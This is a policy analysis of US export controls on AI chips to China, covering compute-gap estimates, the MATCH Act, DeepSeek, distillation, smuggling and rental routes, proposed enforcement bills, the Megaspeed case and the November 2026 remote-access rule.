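The ratio is about 18 to 1. It falls to about 9 to 1 if the five million counts each Blackwell twice, and rises to about 70 to 1 if Huawei made only 200,000 chips. The ratio of chips shipped, about 6 to 1, understates the gap in each case.

This compares two companies' output for one year. The gap between the two countries is different because Nvidia sells Blackwells around the world, Chinese companies rent some of them abroad, and both countries have other chipmakers.

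The research group Epoch AI, which CSIS cites, estimates that the compute going into AI grows about 4.6-fold a year and that better algorithms make it go about three times further each year, for a combined 13.8-fold a year. As a very rough estimate, a country that was 18 times behind and improved at that pace would take about 13 months to reach the other's present position (log 18 ÷ log 13.8 ≈ 1.1). With better algorithms but no additional compute, it would take about two years and seven months. The controls didn't cause the whole delay, because Nvidia was ahead of Huawei before they existed. "Strategic time" here probably means a year or two rather than a decade.

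### The MATCH Act

Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers imported hundreds of older DUV machines from the Netherlands in 2023 and 2024, according to FDD Action. They could because these models fell below the limits in American and Dutch rules. The machines cost about $100 million each and need constant servicing by ASML's engineers. Fedasiuk said that stopping the sale and servicing of such machines was "really our only way" to hold back Huawei's chip production in the near future.

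The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on advanced chipmaking tools. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The legal basis is that the machines contain parts made with American technology. Washington claims authority over chips made in Taiwan on the same basis.

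Singleton's argument for the bill is more about allies than machinery. "Export controls only bite if China can't shop around," he said, and he thought Beijing was exploiting the "seams" between Washington and its partners. McGuire had made a similar case to Congress in November 2025, testifying that the Netherlands and Japan had not fully matched American controls on advanced Chinese factories, and that the gap helped those factories and moved business away from American toolmakers.

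The Dutch government objects to how the US is trying to curb ASML's exports. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch foreign ministry said each country should set its own export rules and called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners". This is a serious problem for Singleton, who counts allies among America's main advantages over China. He would presumably reply that years of diplomatic requests had failed to close the gaps in the controls.

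ASML also has a lot to lose, since China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. This is the self-reliance argument applied to chipmaking machines instead of chips. It may well be true, but Beijing is already spending heavily on its own tools, and McGuire thinks foreign tools are unusually hard for China to replace.

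In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, Castro (2026) warns that sweeping new restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors. He prefers targeted enforcement. His warning applies better to a ban on selling chips than to the MATCH Act, which mostly extends existing limits on American toolmakers to foreign ones.

Lithography may not be the bottleneck. In December 2024, industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had enough DUV machines to process 85,000 wafers a month across its two advanced plants, yet it was producing only about 20,000 at 7 nanometres. Some of the spare capacity was for older chips, but a shortage of American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting chip layers held back 7-nanometre production. If that is still so, SMIC could lose some of its lithography machines without producing fewer AI chips. A servicing ban would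 then take longer to work than Fedasiuk's remarks suggest, though it would still limit how far SMIC could expand.

Congress has also weakened the bill. The MATCH Act is one of three measures lawmakers agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped its outright ban on servicing. ASML and others would instead need American permission to service restricted tools in China, according to Faisal. The effect would depend on licensing policy, which could be strict enough to come close to a ban or lenient enough to keep the machines running. Licensing would also give a president something to offer Beijing, which Singleton wanted to prevent. He has made no known statement on the softened version, which was not yet law as of December 4, 2026.

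### What DeepSeek proved

The best-known evidence against the controls came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab owned by a hedge fund. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a model broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. A week later, its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day.

DeepSeek had reported that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, in 2.788 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. The figure covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments, staff or the purchase of the chips. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

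Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating Chinese AI. American companies could buy more chips, while Chinese engineers had too few and had to learn to use them efficiently. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the compute and the better methods.

This argument has some merit. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, and several of the lab's innovations work around that chip's slow connections well. But the H800 was legal to export until October 2023, so its sale shows that the 2022 rule was badly designed and is little evidence about the stricter rules that followed. CSIS explains that the rule's designers expected Nvidia to need years to develop a compliant chip. But Nvidia could slow the connections on finished A100s by blowing tiny fuses it had built in to deal with manufacturing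 defects, and the H800 needed only minor redesign work.

The efficiency argument has other problems. American labs were also trying to cut their costs, and because DeepSeek published its methods, those labs could use them on far more chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, didn't think scarcity had helped. He said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has also said that the restrictions meant Chinese companies needed two to four times as much compute for the same results. Liang has no reason to make American policy look good, and his claim is a good example of the friction Singleton is looking for.

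According to FDD Action, Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips smuggled into China. If so, the lab most famous for doing without the best chips still sought them out. That would weaken the Brookings argument, but it would only partly support Singleton's, because the controls didn't stop DeepSeek from getting the chips.

### Distillation

A lab can also catch up through distillation, in which it sends a competitor's stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This gives it some of the stronger model's abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them. American labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was looking into signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models without permission.

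CSIS finds the evidence of distillation quite strong, because early DeepSeek models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. That is suggestive, but the models could also have learned the phrase from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on the internet.

Singleton argued on the April call that Congress should treat distillation as an "end run" around export controls (FDD Action's paraphrase), not as a separate issue. The US withholds chips to stop China from using American investment to build advanced AI, and distillation partly defeats that purpose by copying a finished model's abilities. FDD Action wants Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which takes this approach. Singleton is not known to have commented on the bill's details.

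He is right that the two are connected, but distillation is harder to police than chip shipments. Distillers use the same answers that AI companies sell to their customers, and a distiller can look much like any other heavy user. Some labs already make distillation harder by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning.

Distillation also leaves much of the chip advantage intact. A lab can't distil a model until someone else has built it, and it still needs chips to train the copy and serve it to customers. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that China would probably remain a "fast follower" as long as the United States kept its lead in compute.

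### China's chip shortage in late 2026

By November 2026 Chinese companies were openly complaining about a lack of compute. Overseas data centres supplied roughly 30 percent of their AI compute, and new American limits on renting chips there took effect on November 19. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said reduced access could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he told investors. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data centre plans, as Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back*.

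This is probably the best evidence so far that the controls cause friction. Companies don't like to tell investors that their products may be late, although blaming the controls is less embarrassing than blaming themselves. A Maybank analyst expected start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most because they would have to rent compute from larger rivals.

Beijing is responsible for some of the shortage. Reuters reported on November 5 that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong. Those chips would have provided nearly as much compute as all the 910Cs in the briefing's figure for 2025, based on the makers' published specifications.

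The shortage is also pushing Chinese companies towards domestic chips, as the critics predicted. Kok and colleagues found that firms that had treated these chips as a back-up were now prioritising them. But Chinese chipmakers would have to supply much more of the market to replace Nvidia, which one research firm estimates still had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Kerpen put its share at zero. SMIC was already running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

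## How would he stop chips reaching China through smuggling and third countries?

Chinese companies have two main ways to use Nvidia chips that they can't buy directly. One is diversion, in which a company in a country such as Thailand buys servers as if for its own use and then ships them to China. The other is remote access, in which a Chinese company rents servers that stay in a data centre abroad and uses them over a network.

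Shipping a controlled chip to China without a licence has been illegal since October 2022, wherever the shipment starts. But Chinese firms could generally rent remote access to such chips legally if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* In August 2026 a US agency was still trying to establish how Chinese firms did this, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. Washington did not require licences for large rentals until November 19, 2026.

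Singleton's known remarks on evasion are about smuggling and distillation. FDD Action's summary of the April 2026 briefing doesn't discuss renting either.

### Does smuggling show that the controls work?

The largest smuggling case so far became public on March 19, 2026, when the Justice Department unsealed an indictment over more than $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accuse employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, of selling the servers to a front company that sent them to China through brokers. One of the accused, a Super Micro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty. The buyer was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm. Grunewald points out that so many servers would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

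The $2.5 billion is what the front company bought, but less may have reached China. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that arrived there, in April and May 2025, though it also alleges that most of the rest followed.

Singleton had already argued in his September 2025 letter that chip smuggling proves "that controls bite". The April briefing applied the same reasoning to the Super Micro case. Whether that reasoning holds depends on how much smuggled chips cost and how many reach China.

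The evidence on price supports him fairly well. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips may sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. That markup is a real obstacle, though a well-funded AI company might pay it willingly.

Singleton's argument is weaker on quantity. He wrote that the contraband arrives in "small, warranty-free, irregular lots" that can't supply large-scale training. This fits much of what reporters found in 2024, when many sellers had only dozens of chips and one told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. It also fits the 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, or about $270,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

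But smuggling was already larger than this description suggests when he wrote. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips had entered China in about three months, nearly $400 million of them through a single seller. FDD itself had told the Commerce Department that May that smuggling networks had obtained servers containing "hundreds of thousands of advanced chips". He can't be blamed for missing the Super Micro shipments, which weren't yet public.

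### How many chips get through?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit measures processing power, so a stronger chip counts as more than one H100. The smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's compute, not counting what it rents abroad.

Epoch AI reached this figure by two methods and blended the results:

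- **Diversion.** It added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, and scaled it up for cases nobody had detected. The median result was 530,000.
- **Resale.** It multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one moves, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median result was 700,000.

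The first method's weakest number is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but the true figure could plausibly be from 10 to 80 percent. The second method doesn't need that guess, and its result is reassuringly close to the first, though not identical. The two aren't fully independent, because some of the same cases appear in both.

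Trade statistics can also help detect smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, since smugglers have reason to deceive Malaysian customs but less reason to deceive China's. But countries record goods in transit differently, so some of the gap may have another cause.

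Much less is known about how much compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a range too wide to be much use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute, including rentals, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

Grunewald concluded in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". The smuggled part is uncertain. In work published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), he and Tim Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but they extrapolated from known cases, and the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

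His "almost half" is consistent with the other figures. If Chinese companies rent about 30 percent of their compute abroad, as reports in November suggested, and a third of the remainder is smuggled, the total is:

30% + (70% × ⅓) ≈ 53%

Epoch AI's range for smuggling would put it at about 44 to 70 percent. This check is rough because the smuggling figure is for the end of 2025 and the rental figure is for late 2026.

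Even the low end is hard to reconcile with Singleton's view that only a trickle gets through, and it undermines his claim that the controls already constrain China heavily. But it also strengthens his case for better enforcement, which could achieve a lot. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) modelled the effect of stopping smuggling, enforcing limits on renting and withdrawing the H200 licences. America's lead in compute in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. By 2030 it would be between fivefold and seventeenfold, depending mostly on how quickly China expanded its own chip production.

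### Four faults and four bills

BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million in 2024, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. The front company in the Super Micro case ordered servers worth more than twelve times that budget. Chips are one of hundreds of technologies BIS polices, and it also has to watch Russia, Iran and North Korea.

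The April briefing identified four faults in enforcement. FDD Action attributes the diagnosis to Singleton and Fedasiuk jointly, but lists the bills as its own priorities for Congress.

The first fault is that BIS lacks technical capacity, which the BIS STRENGTH Act is meant to improve. In the Bangkok case, an official who knew how much electricity AI servers use could have asked where OBON planned to install and power them.

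Insiders also have too little incentive to report violations. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give informants a share of the fines. This is probably the most promising of the four, because smuggling on this scale involves many people who can see that something is wrong, such as salespeople, freight agents and data centre staff.

The third fault is that companies can treat civil penalties as a cost of doing business. The ECRA Penalty Increase Act, named after the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, would raise them. The maximum civil fine is now twice the value of the transaction or about $370,000, whichever is higher. Suppose a smuggler buys $100 million of servers and sells them for $150 million to $200 million. If the chance of being caught and fined in full is 25 percent, the expected fine is $50 million, which leaves an expected profit of zero to $50 million before other costs. Prison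 sentences of up to 20 years are a stronger deterrent, but only for people American courts can reach.

Finally, the briefers thought the time limits for bringing cases were too short for investigators to unravel complicated networks. The Statute of Limitations Extension Act would lengthen them. The usual limit is five years, and the chip controls date from October 2022, so the limit won't bar any case under them until October 2027. The bill would help with future cases, but the time limit can't explain weak enforcement so far.

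All four bills were before the House in April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee was about to take up a group of export control bills. None of the four is known to have become law since.

### Tracking the chips

FDD Action also wants Congress to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill or another must-pass bill. The act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. FDD Action listed it among its priorities in April, but Singleton is not known to have discussed it.

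One method is to time a chip's reply. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have signed. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away:

(10 ms ÷ 2) × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

A server in Singapore could therefore use a fast reply to confirm that a chip was still in or near Malaysia, since southern China is well over 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a poor connection can also cause delay. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but BIS would at least know from the missing replies where to send an inspector.

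Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers increasingly see location checks as a good option. These checks would be most useful against bulk diversion, but they would do nothing about renting, because a rented chip is still where its owner says it is.

### The rule that might have closed both routes

The Biden administration tried to deal with third countries through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which divided the world into three groups. About 18 close allies could buy advanced chips freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries remained largely cut off. Most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, would each be limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. Companies that met strict security standards could qualify for more.

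The limits would have restricted renting as well as smuggling, because a data centre can't rent out chips it couldn't buy. But they would also have capped how much AI friendly countries could have. Chip companies and several of those countries' governments objected, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one, and it didn't formally repeal most of the old rule until November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

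FDD's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a comment to the Commerce Department, supported keeping the AI diffusion rule and improving it. It was published on May 15, after the administration had abandoned the rule. FDD called the effort to prevent diversion while supplying allies "appropriate and critical". It recommended giving priority to countries that screen foreign investment, match American export controls, protect their research and support US foreign policy. It also wanted the security standards for data centres to cover their contractors and connected equipment. FDD published the comment in its own name, and although the footnotes cite Singleton's work, that doesn't show he wrote it. He is not known to have taken a position on the rule's repeal.

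On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that advanced chips sold to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad needed a licence. In FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (June 2026), Burnham argued that dropping the AI Diffusion Rule had left this requirement in doubt for a year, during which American firms might have sold such subsidiaries an unknown number of chips. He objected that the guidance let buyers keep using the chips and imposed no new duty on sellers to check their customers. He wanted Commerce to start cutting off access to chips obtained unlawfully, and Congress to investigate.

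"Admits" is Burnham's interpretation, and his brief is unclear about whether the sales were legal, because he calls them illicit but also says the licence requirement was partly suspended. BIS had required licences for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, since October 2023. Morrison Foerster agrees that the status of some older guidance became unclear after May 2025, so Burnham had good reason to criticise the confusion, even if the requirement had never lapsed.

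### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, seems to have used one of these routes and may have used both. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and couldn't locate the other 50,000. The missing chips outnumber the roughly 40,000 H200s that Grunewald thinks have entered mainland China under the new licences. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them in other warehouses, but didn't say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The Wall Street Journal saw records of the company arranging to send nearly $12 billion of chips to China, but they don't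 show what arrived.

*US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the delay by saying "commerce has the pen". Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. If so, more staff and higher fines wouldn't have solved the problem, because BIS already had a suspect and other departments were urging it to act. FDD Action also backs the Interagency Dispute Resolution Act, which is meant to stop disputed licence cases from becoming approvals by default. The act comes closer to addressing the problem, though a dispute over a delayed blacklisting is different from one over a licence.

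The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. (They are not related.) US officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. He resigned on November 12, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). Nvidia's chair then said the board did not intend to bring him back, as Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, reported.

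Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO on November 23. President Trump had called for this and took credit for it, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). Huang's testimony to Congress did not establish how many chips had reached China, according to *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026).

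Commerce put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List the day Huang returned. McGuire said the listing would have "ZERO effect" because it left out a key provision, according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026). That may be too harsh, since listed firms struggle to get spare parts and updates. But Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so the listing came 17 months too late to prevent those sales.

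### The November rule

The new rule has two main parts for data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. They also need one to send the chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country.

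The threshold is 12 million points on the processing score that BIS uses for chips. An H100 scores about 16,000 and a B200 about 36,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

This is far too little to train a leading model. A Chinese company could still try to rent a few hundred chips at each of many sites. BIS counts linked data centres together to prevent this. Chips at unlinked sites would be poorly suited to a large training run, but those chips could still run finished models for customers, because that work is easier to divide between sites.

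Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until about mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS made "contestable" claims about whether some past rentals were legal, so operators may face trouble over rentals they thought were permitted.

The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that renting chips to Chinese labs was a policy Washington chose rather than a crime, and that it helped keep the world on American technology. The United States can't take back chips sold to China, but it can order a data centre to cut off a customer, so renting gives it better leverage than the H20 and H200 sales Singleton opposed. But a Chinese lab keeps any model it trains before the cutoff.

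Singleton has made no known statement on Megaspeed or the November rule. The rule does much of what he has broadly asked for, but it depends on exporters and data centres knowing who their customers really are, and a shell company can rent chips as easily as it can buy them. BIS must now handle licence applications for five more countries, though it reportedly didn't write the rule. Rhodium Group says the Treasury and the National Security Council did, and a Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen that happen.
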